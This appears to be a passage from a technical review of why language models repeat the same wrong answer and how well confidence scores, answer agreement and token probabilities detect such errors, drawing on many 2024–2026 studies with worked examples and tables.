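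The study counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine models from 2024: Qwen2.5 at five sizes from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 and 3.2 at four sizes from 1 to 70 billion. The questions came from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of school science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

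Other studies find that many errors persist across repeated samples, though they count them differently. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) examined 17 wrong TriviaQA answers, nine from a DeepSeek model and eight from Claude Sonnet. Three further samples all supported the wrong answer in four of the DeepSeek cases and two of the Sonnet cases. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), three models answered 150 questions 16 times each. When the majority was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 samples in 43% of cases. In the other 57%, no method of choosing among the samples could have found the right answer, but the samples were not necessarily unanimous, since they could include several different wrong answers.

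The pattern extends to diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill it in over many steps instead of writing from left to right. Amador Díaz López (2026), in *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models*, ran four of them 20 times on each of 400 questions, for a total of 1,600 model-question pairs. All 20 runs gave the same answer in 84% of the pairs. The paper labels 78 pairs "stable-wrong", which is 4.9% of all pairs and 13.4% of the pairs whose most common answer was wrong.

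That label understates the problem because it covers only answers that also settle early within each run. The percentages imply about 582 wrong modal answers, but only 256 pairings showed any disagreement. Even if all 256 were wrong, about 326 unanimous answers must also have been wrong. So at least 56% of the errors were unanimous, and at least 24% of unanimous answers were wrong.

### How well do confidence scores detect these errors?

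Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each model and source of questions. The errors in one set were all self-consistent, and those in the other were all inconsistent. The two sets matched in their number of errors and their number of correct answers, so differences in size could not affect the comparison. The table gives the range of AUROCs over four models and the two sources. Sequence probability is the average log-probability of the tokens in an answer.

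| Score | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |

Semantic entropy went from the best of the three scores to the worst. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, its AUROC fell from 0.882 to 0.461, slightly worse than guessing.

Part of that fall is built into the test. Suppose that every wrong answer has an entropy of zero, because the researchers chose the errors for their unanimity, and that a share u of the correct answers also has zero entropy. A random correct answer then ties with a random wrong one with probability u and otherwise looks less certain. Ties count half, so

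AUROC = u/2,

which cannot exceed 0.5. If 92% of the correct answers were unanimous, the AUROC would be 0.46, about what Llama scored. (Values slightly above 0.5 can occur if the entropy comes from a fresh batch of samples.) A low score here mostly confirms that the chosen errors were unanimous.

The high scores on inconsistent errors overstate how well detection works in general, because those errors all had some disagreement to detect. On an ordinary mix of errors, the AUROC would fall between the scores for the self-consistent and inconsistent sets. For instance, if half of Llama's SciQ errors were self-consistent, semantic entropy would score about 0.67.

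The declines for sequence probability and P(True) are better evidence that self-consistent errors are hard to detect, because the researchers did not use those scores to select the errors. P(True) still did better than guessing in every case, and adding a second model's hidden states improved detection further.

### Models from the second half of 2026

No one appears to have published a count of identical wrong answers for the newest models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) comes closest. It tested 18 models six times on each of 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The most reliable model, GPT-6.2 Astra, failed on 2.2% of attempts.

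The published results also show how often failures repeat. The probability that three more attempts would fail after one failure is the chance that all four attempts fail divided by the chance that a single attempt fails.

| Model | One attempt fails | Four attempts all fail | Three more fail after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.2% | 2.1% | about 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 6.6% | 4.7% | 71% |
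| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4.4% | 3.0% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31.3% | 16.4% | 52% |

Nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's few errors were thus on prompts that it failed repeatedly. With less reasoning, the model failed 5.1% of single attempts, but the chance of four failures in a row was still 2.1%. The extra reasoning seems to have removed the occasional errors and left the persistent ones, much as larger size did in Tan and colleagues' older models.

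These figures don't show how often unanimous answers are wrong, because Kelly and colleagues recorded whether each attempt failed but not whether the wrong answers matched. A model that miscounts the mugs may give a different number each time. The researchers also selected prompts that earlier models had failed, so the rates don't describe everyday use. A few of Claude Fable 5.2's failures were refusals.

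*Into the Unknown* (2026) measures how consistently late-2026 models grade AI agents' work on open research problems. GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of submissions the same overall grade in all four runs, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. The paper warns that a consistent judge may still disagree with experts, and separately checks the grades against expert criticisms.

### Why the rates differ

Question difficulty accounts for much of the spread. In the finance study, 60% of wrong answers and 93% of right answers were highly consistent. If those percentages stayed the same but the questions were hard enough that the model got 52% of them wrong, as GPT-4.1 did on GPQA, the share of consistent answers that are wrong would rise from 5.8% to about 41%, not far from the 48% that Ding found. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured agreement differently, but it shows that the rate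 can rise sevenfold without the model's errors becoming any more consistent.

Selecting questions because models fail them has a similar effect. So do mistakes in the answer key, because a model that always gives the right answer will then be marked wrong every time.

Whether a wrong answer appears unanimous also depends on the number of samples and the temperature. In the earlier example, the model puts 0.90 on a wrong option. Four samples will all give that option 66% of the time, 15 samples 21%, and 50 samples 0.5%. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5, the value that Tan and colleagues used, would raise the 0.90 to 0.995, and 15 samples would then all match 93% of the time. Studies with different settings could therefore count the same bias as either a self-consistent or an inconsistent error.

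Answer format affects how likely wrong answers are to match. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. If a model gives six wrong answers to a question and five are identical, the chance that two picked at random match is (5 × 4)/(6 × 5), or 0.67. The ranges below cover two sizes of Qwen3, each with its reasoning mode on and off.

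| Questions | Format | Chance that two wrong answers match |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | whole number, 0 to 999 | 0.10–0.26 |
| MATH-500 | open-ended | 0.30–0.51 |
| MMLU-Pro | ten options | 0.59–0.77 |
| GPQA Diamond | four options | 0.61–0.77 |

The small number of options only partly explains why wrong answers agree. If the models picked wrong answers at random, two would match a third of the time with four options and a ninth of the time with ten, yet the measured rates are high and nearly equal. The models must have favoured particular wrong options. The finance results also differ from the general pattern, since 83% of the errors on free-form calculations were highly consistent, compared with 48% to 60% on the three multiple-choice sets.

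Multiple choice weakens agreement as a signal in another way, because some answers are right by chance. Gemma 3 12B got 38.6% of GPQA questions right. If it answered some questions reliably and picked evenly at random among the four options on the rest, it answered about 18% reliably, and more than half of its right answers were luck. Althoubi calculates that, under this assumption, no score based on the model's own output could exceed an AUROC of 0.735, since nothing distinguishes a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Agreement reached 0.605, which is still poor, but less so compared with 0.735 than with a perfect 1.

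In long answers, a false claim can make the next one look more certain. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the factual claims in long texts by Qwen3 models. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run. These later claims were nearly four times as common as the first ones. The comparison covers only false claims, so it doesn't rule out that entropy also falls on true claims later in a text.

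Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, prove how much agreement is enough to guarantee a right answer, given how widely the errors scatter. Let p* be the probability of the right answer and β that of the most probable wrong one, and define

L = (1 − p*)/β.

L is 1 if a single wrong answer accounts for all the errors, and 4 if four wrong answers share them equally. When the modal answer is wrong, its probability is β = (1 − p*)/L, which cannot exceed 1/L. Agreement above 1/L, measured with enough samples, therefore guarantees that the modal answer is right. Agreement above 25% is enough if errors are spread evenly over four answers, but no level of agreement is enough if they all fall on one.

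To estimate L, Khanbayov and Kurban redrew the same charts in eight styles and had three small vision-language models answer questions about them. Among the questions with a wrong modal answer, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50, depending on the model, which corresponds to a threshold of 67% to 75%. Half of those questions had a lower L and so needed a higher threshold, which makes the median an unsafe cut-off. Calculating L also requires knowing the right answer, so users can only estimate it from similar questions.

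The way a model was trained can affect whether its majority answer becomes more accurate as agreement rises. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) compares methods of distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher". It sampled 16 answers per problem on problems unlike those used in training. As agreement rose above 0.6, the accuracy of the majority answer climbed from 60% to 89% with one training method but fell from 53% to 43% with another.

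## What makes a model favour the same wrong answer?

Experiments that change one thing at a time show that option order, the surrounding prompt and associations in the training data can each push a model towards one wrong answer. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, probably strengthens such preferences, but the evidence comes from comparisons in which other things also differed. Different models also give many of the same wrong answers, which suggests common causes but doesn't identify them.

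### The order of the options

A model that favours the first option can show high agreement on a question even when it has no information about the answer. Suppose it would give four options equal weight if their order had no effect, but being first multiplies an option's weight by eight. It then gives the first option a probability of 8/11, or 73%, and each of the others 9%. If the right answer is equally likely to be in any position, the model is right 25% of the time.

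The same lean does little harm when the model otherwise strongly favours one answer. If, before the lean is applied, the model gives the right answer 100 times the weight of each other option, and a wrong option comes first, the right answer still gets 100/110, or 91%, of the probability.

Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, isolated the effect of position in three current "decision models", which return a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. Each list held five copies of a correct choice, identical except for their random IDs. Munot rotated the lists so that every copy appeared once in every position. A model without position bias would choose each position 20% of the time. Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions chose whichever copy came first 76% to 98% of the time, depending on the dataset. TypeSafe AI's Jev had a weaker and less regular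 bias. It chose the first copy 66% of the time on one dataset and the last copy 56% of the time on another.

Position mattered much less when only one option was correct. Moving the correct tool from first to tenth place in a list changed the accuracy of Jev and d1 by at most four percentage points. This fits the calculation above, in which position decides the answer mainly when content does not. The experiment with copies cannot show how often position leads to a wrong answer, because every copy was correct.

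Ding looked for position effects on 48 ordinary exam questions from GPQA, chosen so that each letter was the correct answer to 12 of them. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini answered every question 50 times with the options in their original order, and again in two random orders.

| | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority accuracy, original order | 50% | 46% |
| Majority accuracy, shuffled | 29% | 39% |
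| Questions where the majority kept the same content | 35% | 56% |
| Majority answers that were D | about 16% | about 15% |

A model that chose by content alone would give the same answer after the options were reordered. GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer changed on 65% of the questions, so high agreement on a letter often did not reflect a stable preference for the option it labelled. Both models also avoided D, whichever option it labelled.

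The fall in accuracy from 50% to 29% after shuffling is harder to interpret. Each letter was correct equally often in the original order, so a preference for certain letters should have lowered accuracy about as much before shuffling as after. The model may have seen some of the questions in their original order during training, which would have helped it only before shuffling. Chance may also explain some of the fall, since the 95% intervals (35–65% and 19–41%) overlap.

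Some majority answers would have changed even without shuffling. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Ding's main data and found that GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer differed between two sets of samples on 40% of GPQA questions. Different people had often collected those sets using their own prompts. The shuffle test is therefore good evidence that position affects answers, but it doesn't reliably show how many errors position causes.

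### An attractive wrong option

Agreement on wrong answers also occurs in AIME problems, which have no options to reorder. Zhang and colleagues asked how much of it follows from a stable preference for particular wrong answers to each question. They worked with runs, each a set of samples for one question, and measured agreement in the runs whose majority answer was wrong. Their index is

Γ = (average agreement in wrong runs) / d, where d = (1 − p)/(C − 1).

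Here p is the accuracy of a single sample, C is the number of possible answers, and d is the probability each wrong answer would have if errors were spread evenly. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, p was 0.474, so d was 0.526/3, or 0.175. The index was 4.94, which means about 87% of the samples in a wrong run gave the same wrong answer.

They then simulated how much agreement fixed preferences would produce. To predict each run, they used only the other runs of the same question to estimate how often the model was right and how popular each wrong answer was, so that the run's own votes didn't affect its prediction. They drew independent votes with those probabilities and kept the simulated runs that had a wrong majority.

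Coverage is the ratio of the simulated index to the observed one. Since d cancels, it equals simulated agreement divided by observed agreement. If a wrong answer has a 70% share in the other runs and an 84% share of the samples in the run under test, coverage is 0.70/0.84, or 0.83.

| Models | GPQA | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 family | 0.81–0.93 | 0.59–0.78 |
| Five open-weight Qwen and Gemma models | 1.00–1.01 | 1.01–1.06 |

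For the GPT-4.1 family, a simulation that spread wrong votes evenly over the wrong answers had a coverage of only 0.34 to 0.55, so the models strongly favoured particular wrong answers. On GPQA, this pattern largely persisted when the prompt changed, since runs by other people predicted most of the agreement.

On AIME, the samples within a run agreed with one another more than expected from the other runs. Zhang and colleagues ran another simulation in which preferences could vary from run to run. It produced more agreement than they had observed, so this variation could account for the gap.

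The difference between the two rows of the table has no clear explanation, because the rows differ in both model family and sampling method. All the GPT-4.1 data came from Ding's course participants, who used varied prompts. Zhang and colleagues generated all the open-weight data themselves, using one method and four runs of 32 samples per question. Accuracy alone does not explain the difference. Qwen3.5-122B was right on 22% of AIME samples, within the GPT-4.1 family's range of 12% to 38%, and still had a coverage of 1.04.

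The sampling method seems the more likely explanation. If every run uses the same model, prompt and settings, all the samples come from one answer distribution, so coverage should be close to 1 for any model. A separate simulation confirmed that the values slightly above 1 arise because a few runs give only a rough estimate of the preferences. If prompts differ, each may favour a different wrong answer, which lowers coverage. In either case, the decomposition measures how stable a wrong preference is but doesn't identify its source, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

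### Associations in the training data

A wrong preference can come from a pattern in the training text that usually holds but has exceptions. To test this in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and an employer. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute; otherwise the attribute was random. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on versions of the data that differed only in ρ.

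As ρ rose, methods for detecting made-up answers became less accurate, and most failed when ρ was 0.9. These methods included entropy, token probabilities and a classifier that used the model's internal states. Models that had learned to reply "I don't know" about unfamiliar people did so less often as ρ rose, and their recall of facts from training also got worse. Larger models, up to a billion parameters, were no more resistant.

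The experiment changed only the strength of the association, which shows that this strength caused the failures, at least in small models. The detection methods failed in the same way when an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained further on invented profiles.

Suppose there are 100 cities and ρ is 0.9. Someone with a given surname was then born in the linked city with probability 0.9 + 0.1/100, or about 90%. A model that has learned the pattern but nothing about a particular person should give that city a probability of about 90%.

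If the pattern also holds for new people, this confidence is calibrated on average. But the model still gives 90% to the wrong city for each person who doesn't fit the pattern.

The evidence from larger models is only correlational. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller models questions from SimpleQA and took the majority of ten answers. They also measured how often the names in the question and the answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. Agreement and stated confidence were higher when the names appeared together more often. For the two smaller models, detection methods also did worse on these questions, and most were barely better than chance when the names appeared together most often.

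The researchers could not change these models' training data. Names that often appear together may also belong to better-known subjects, about which the data contains more text of every kind. The association itself may therefore not have raised the agreement.

### Errors on facts the model knows

A model can also give a confident wrong answer to a question that it answers correctly under another prompt. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, they first selected questions that it answered correctly in all six attempts, which they treated as evidence of knowledge. They then asked the same questions with different surrounding text, including prompts that simply requested accurate answers.

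The models got 4% to 14% of these known facts wrong, depending on the model, the prompt and the set of questions. For example, Llama 3.1 8B first named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the Arctic fox under a prompt that asked for "truthful and meticulously accurate" responses.

Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known facts were made with high certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) had earlier reported a similar range, 10% to 40%. Unlike extra samples, a different prompt might bring back the right answer.

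The models probably had the right information. Simhi and colleagues tried to correct errors by shifting the models' internal activations in a direction associated with correct answers. This fixed 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts but only 5% to 7% of the errors on facts the models had never answered correctly.

The question stayed the same, so the change in the surrounding text must have caused most of the new errors. A few may reflect chance, since six correct attempts do not guarantee a seventh. It is less clear which part of the text was responsible, because the later prompts added instructions but also included only one worked example instead of three.

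### Instruction tuning

Further training can increase agreement without changing which answer is most popular. Suppose a base model puts 50% on a wrong answer, 30% on the right one and 20% on a third. If training sharpens the distribution by raising each probability to the fourth power and rescaling, the figures become 87%, 11% and 2%. The most popular answer is still wrong, but agreement on it has risen from 50% to 87%. When this loss of variety is severe, researchers call it mode collapse.

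*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) measured this concentration in models that have long been superseded. One prompt described someone drawing a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. The correct probability of red was 50.2%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

Across eight open models, entropy was lower in the chat versions than in the base versions, by an average of 0.50, 0.36 and 1.19 bits on three sets of problems. The chat models also had biases unrelated to the numbers. When a prompt listed purple before white, GPT-4o-mini put most of its probability on purple for each of the 100 pairs of numbers tested.

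This comparison does not fully isolate the effect of tuning. Only the chat models received an instruction to match the numbers, and the base models often put much of their probability on words that were not valid answers. Either color was a possible outcome of each draw, so the experiment measured excessive concentration of probability rather than wrong answers.

Newer results are consistent with an effect of tuning but do not prove one. Nakkiran and colleagues, for example, found overconfidence in many tuned models. Ding suggests that tuning may explain why GPT-4.1 had higher agreement than GPT-4.1 mini without being more accurate, but the study did not test this explanation.

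Simhi and colleagues found confident errors on known facts in both base and tuned models, so tuning cannot be the only source of such errors. A cleaner test would compare a model's answers to the same questions and prompts before and after tuning, to see whether its wrong answers agree with each other more often after tuning.

### Errors that different models share

If several separately trained models give the same wrong answer, the cause is probably something they share, such as their training text or the question itself. Estimates of how often this happens vary widely, partly because studies count it differently.

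In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper attributes this to shared misconceptions. A majority vote of all 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone got 90.5%.

The 87% is less striking than it looks. The paper does not explain how it treats questions that only one model got wrong, where agreement is automatically 100%. If the figure is the share of wrong answers that fall on the most popular wrong option, it would be high even for random errors. It would average 67% for two models picking at random among three wrong options, and 63% for three models.

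In a small test of models from different companies, Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, their majority answers matched 50% to 71% of the time. Ding estimated that chance would produce matches 27% to 38% of the time, after allowing for each model's preferences among the answer letters. The excess was statistically significant for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not for Claude Opus 4.7, which got only 12 of the same questions wrong as GPT-4.1.

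*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied many more models, using answers from two public leaderboards. On both, when two models were wrong, they chose the same answer well above the chance rate. Agreement was higher between more accurate models and between models from the same company, but these patterns come from a regression, which cannot show their cause. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute to the agreement.

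By contrast, Tan and colleagues found little overlap. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors.

| Study | Format | Questions counted | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manrique and colleagues | four options | those that models got wrong | 87% | not given |
| Ding | four options | those both models got wrong | 50–71% | 27–38% |
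| Kim and colleagues, 71 models | four options | those both models got wrong | 60% | 33% |
| Kim and colleagues, 349 models | mostly ten options | those both models got wrong | 42% | 13% |
| Tan and colleagues | free text | all self-consistent errors of the first model | 9.6% | not given |

The low figure is compatible with the others because Tan and colleagues set a much stricter test. They included questions that the second model got right, and they required it to repeat the error consistently. Suppose the second model is wrong on 30% of the questions, gives the same wrong answer every time on half of those, and matches the first model's answer on 64% of that half. The overlap is then 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.64, or 9.6%, even though the 64% is close to Kim and colleagues' 60%. These three rates are invented, so they show only that the results can be reconciled.

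Answer format widens the gap, as it does for repeated samples from one model. When two models are both wrong about a true-or-false claim, they always give the same answer.

Studies of errors on true-or-false claims also show why an unrelated model may share almost as many errors as a related one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

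p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims and r is the correlation between their errors. If both error rates are 20%, independent errors coincide on 4% of false claims. A correlation of 0.36 raises this to 9.8%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it only to 8.2%.

Gorbett and colleagues found an even smaller benefit in practice. They used simple classifiers to judge claims from the internal activations of 15 open-weight models. Pairing models from different families rather than the same one lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second kind of classifier, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Pairing a model with a less related one does not reduce shared errors much if the less related model makes more errors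 of its own.

In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) prove that when all models share a source of error, some errors remain no matter how many models are added, even if their answers are combined in the best possible way.

Simhi and colleagues' results suggest that errors on known facts are more specific to each model. When two models were compared, both missed 9% to 16% of the questions that at least one missed. This overlap was low but above chance, since independent errors at the observed rates would give roughly 2% to 7%.

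Models can choose the same wrong answer without sharing a misconception. Manrique and colleagues examined the ten questions that the fewest models answered correctly. Two required a document that the prompt did not include, one concerned a court ruling that was probably too recent for the models' training data, and one had a contradictory option, "thirty percent (10%)". On two others, the correct choice was "both" or "none", but the models tended to pick a concrete option. Ding found that all four models answered D on a GPQA question whose key listed B, so the key may be wrong.

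## Do token probabilities or longer reasoning avoid the problem?

Neither reliably avoids the problem. Token probabilities help somewhat to predict which questions a model gets wrong, but they are a weak guide to which of several conflicting answers to one question is right. A model makes fewer errors with longer reasoning, but the remaining errors match one another more often, and the probability of the final answer token becomes a poorer guide to whether the answer is right.

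### The probability of an answer after the reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning first, the probability of the answer token differs from the probability that repeated sampling estimates. Write q for the question, r for a chain of reasoning and a for an answer. Then

P(a | q) = Σ P(r | q) × P(a | q, r), summed over every possible chain r.

Repeated sampling estimates the left side of the equation. The answer token's probability in a single reply is only the last factor, P(a | q, r), which is conditional on that reply's reasoning chain, r.

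Suppose a model samples ten chains of reasoning, seven leading to A and three to C, and after each chain it gives that chain's answer a probability of 99.9%. Only 70% of the chains agree on A, but the token probabilities are equally high for both answers. If all ten chains led to the same wrong answer, agreement would be 100% and the token probabilities would still be 99.9%. Token probabilities can therefore expose a systematic error only if they tend to be lower when the reasoning has gone wrong, which has to be tested experimentally.

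### Averages over the whole chain

One simple approach is to average the model's uncertainty over every token it writes. The uncertainty at each step is the entropy of the model's probability distribution over possible next tokens. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna measured this average for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the GPQA science questions. The replies averaged 602 tokens, only one of which was the answer letter.

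| Tokens | Mean entropy |
|---|---|
| Whole reply | 0.2232 nats |
| Everything except the answer | 0.2237 nats |
| Answer token | 0.0536 nats |

The average token entropy is almost the same with or without the answer token. If the model went from complete certainty to an even split between the four options, the answer token's entropy would rise by 1.39 nats (a nat is the unit of entropy under natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits), but the average over 602 tokens would rise by only 0.002. Bahuguna concludes that the average mostly measures how fluent the prose is, which helps explain why it failed as a rule for deciding when to vote. The table comes from a subset of replies that Bahuguna cannot reconstruct because nobody recorded the random seed, but the full set shows the same pattern.

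Averaging over part of the chain has a different weakness. The published method DeepConf averages token confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and scores each chain by its lowest window average. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested it on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, drawing 16 chains for each of 500 math problems. The AUROCs below compare right and wrong chains for the same problem.

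| Score | MATH-500 (competition problems) | GSM8K (grade-school problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Length alone, shorter is better | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest window, with the effect of length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Wrong chains tended to be longer, and a longer chain has more chances to contain a window with low average confidence. Confidence also drifts slowly, so averaging over 2,048 tokens does not smooth out the drift. Mallappa confirmed this within single MATH-500 chains, where the lowest window average fell by 0.74 on the confidence scale as the measured part of the chain grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. It fell by only 0.15 when Mallappa shuffled the tokens, which removes the slow drift.

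Only 31 of the MATH-500 problems and 96 of the GSM8K problems had both right and wrong answers to compare. The 95% interval for the 0.486 is 0.372 to 0.607, so the score could still contain a modest signal that length does not explain.

### The answer-token margin

Measuring at the answer token avoids the dilution. Bahuguna defines the answer-token margin as

margin = ln P(letter the model wrote) − ln P(most probable other letter).

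If the model gives C a probability of 0.98 and A a probability of 0.01, and writes C, the margin between them is ln 98, or 4.6 nats, which corresponds to odds of 98 to 1. A margin of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to 1.

The service that ran the model returned only the five most probable tokens at each position. In 261 of the 12,672 replies, these included no second option letter, so Bahuguna subtracted the lowest returned log-probability instead. The true margin in those replies is at least as large as the calculated one, because the missing letters were no more probable than any returned token.

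The most informative replies are dissenting samples, whose answer differs from the most common one for that question. If the model gave two options similar probabilities when it reached the answer token, dissenting samples should have small margins. Bahuguna specified a test in advance and ran it on 69 questions that no earlier analysis had used. The median margin of dissenting samples was at least 20.4 nats, or odds of more than 700 million to 1, and at least 75.5% of these samples had margins above 10 nats.

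Bahuguna concludes that dissenting samples are as committed to their answers as agreeing ones. The registered test supports this only indirectly, because it set minimum values for the dissenting samples' margins and did not compare the two groups. But it does rule out uncertainty at the last step as the main reason samples disagree. The disagreement more likely arises earlier, when the model writes one chain of reasoning rather than another.

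### Between questions and within a question

A margin can help identify hard questions even if it doesn't help choose between answers to the same question. Bahuguna measured both effects using the share of samples with a margin above 10 nats.

| Comparison | Right minus wrong | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All samples pooled over 198 questions | +0.0586 | 0.0160 to 0.0994 |
| Within each question, averaged over 186 questions | −0.0142 | −0.0501 to 0.0215 |

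In the pooled comparison, 82.0% of right answers and 76.2% of wrong ones had margins above 10 nats. Within a question, the difference was indistinguishable from zero. (Twelve questions drop out because all their samples were right or all were wrong.)

An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose every sample on an easy question has a margin above 10 nats, while on a hard question 60% of right samples and 60% of wrong samples do. The model is right on 90% of the easy samples and 10% of the hard ones. If we pool equal numbers of samples from the two questions, 96% of right answers have margins above 10 nats, but only 64% of wrong answers do. Yet within each question, right and wrong answers are equally likely to have a margin that large.

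For systematic errors, the pooled comparison matters more. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, there are no conflicting samples to choose between, so the user has to distinguish that question from ones the model gets right. A gap of six percentage points helps little with this. Bahuguna also did not test whether the margin adds anything once agreement is known, so the two may overlap.

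Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found a stronger signal when comparing answers across questions in four larger models that did not use a reasoning mode. The option letter's probability had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, against 0.51 to 0.68 for the models' stated confidence. Kumaran drew one answer per question, so these figures don't measure whether the probabilities separate conflicting answers to the same question.

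*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) had already distinguished between the two comparisons. Bahuguna reports that all the confidence signals that earlier paper tested did at least somewhat better than chance within a question. Bahuguna's null result may therefore not hold in general, since it comes from one signal and one small model.

### When the model commits to an answer

Bahuguna saw only that the model was committed by the time it reached the answer token. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) looked for when the model commits. They trained a simple classifier to detect wrong answers from token uncertainty in the opening of a chain, varying the length of this opening from 128 to 2,048 tokens, and compared it with a classifier that used the whole chain.

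If the model commits to a wrong approach early, its later tokens may look confident and dilute the earlier signs of uncertainty, so a classifier that uses only the opening should do better than one that uses the whole chain. The reverse should hold if the model stays unsure throughout. Bahuguna reports a commitment point in 14 of the 23 pairings of model and question set.

The method slightly favors the openings because it compares the best of six opening lengths with the whole chain. Thoria and colleagues also left out pairings where the model was almost always right or usually wrong and the classifier was barely better than guessing. Their results suggest that token uncertainty can sometimes signal an error before the model commits to an answer. But they used one chain per question, so they did not test whether this signal appears when every chain leads to the same wrong answer.

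### The same answer after different prompts

A token probability also depends on the prompt, even when the answer stays the same. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took one model answer to each question and measured the probability of that exact answer after different prompts. They tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Their score is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, so a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

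| Text before the answer | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| The question, then "Answer:" | 0.568 |
| The same, with "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply | 0.549 |
| An instruction to give only a short guess | about 0.72 |
| A request for a guess and a probability, which had produced the answer | 0.757 |

(The 0.72 follows from the differences Kim and Kang report.) The position of "Answer:" made little difference, but the instruction mattered a lot. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the prompt must have changed how the answers ranked.

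The average score also rose, from 0.149 after the plain question to 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answers. Across 20 pairings of model and question set, the scores were below the model's accuracy in 18 after the plain question and above it in all 20 after the other prompt. A recalibration map fitted to one prompt did not work for the other.

Part of the rise came from scoring each answer under the prompt that had generated it. Kim and Kang also had the same model answer each question again under a different instruction. Under the original prompt, the original answer scored 0.187 higher on average than the second one. When both were scored after the plain question, they differed by only 0.008. A high token probability thus partly reflects how well an answer fits the text before it. Kim and Kang did not test reasoning, which puts far more text before the answer.

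### Reasoning makes its own conclusion probable

In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested this effect of reasoning in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They used the prediction rejection ratio to measure how well confidence ranks answers. The ratio is 1 if discarding the least confident answers removes errors as fast as possible, and 0 if it removes them no faster than discarding answers at random.

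For one 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on general-knowledge questions about pictures, the ratio for answer probability fell from 0.498 when the model answered directly to 0.141 when it reasoned first. Welch and colleagues suspected that the answer was easy to predict because the reasoning already contained it. They therefore masked every mention of the final answer in the reasoning and measured the probability of the same answer again.

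| Text before the answer | Prediction rejection ratio |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 |
| Reasoning | 0.141 |
| Reasoning with the answer masked | 0.475 |
| Reasoning with as many random tokens masked | 0.210 |

Masking the answer restored most of the lost ranking ability, while masking random tokens restored little. The last three rows are based on the same answers, so changes in accuracy cannot explain the differences between them. On a set of visual mathematics problems, masking the answer also helped, but masking random tokens made ranking considerably worse, so the comparison is less clear.

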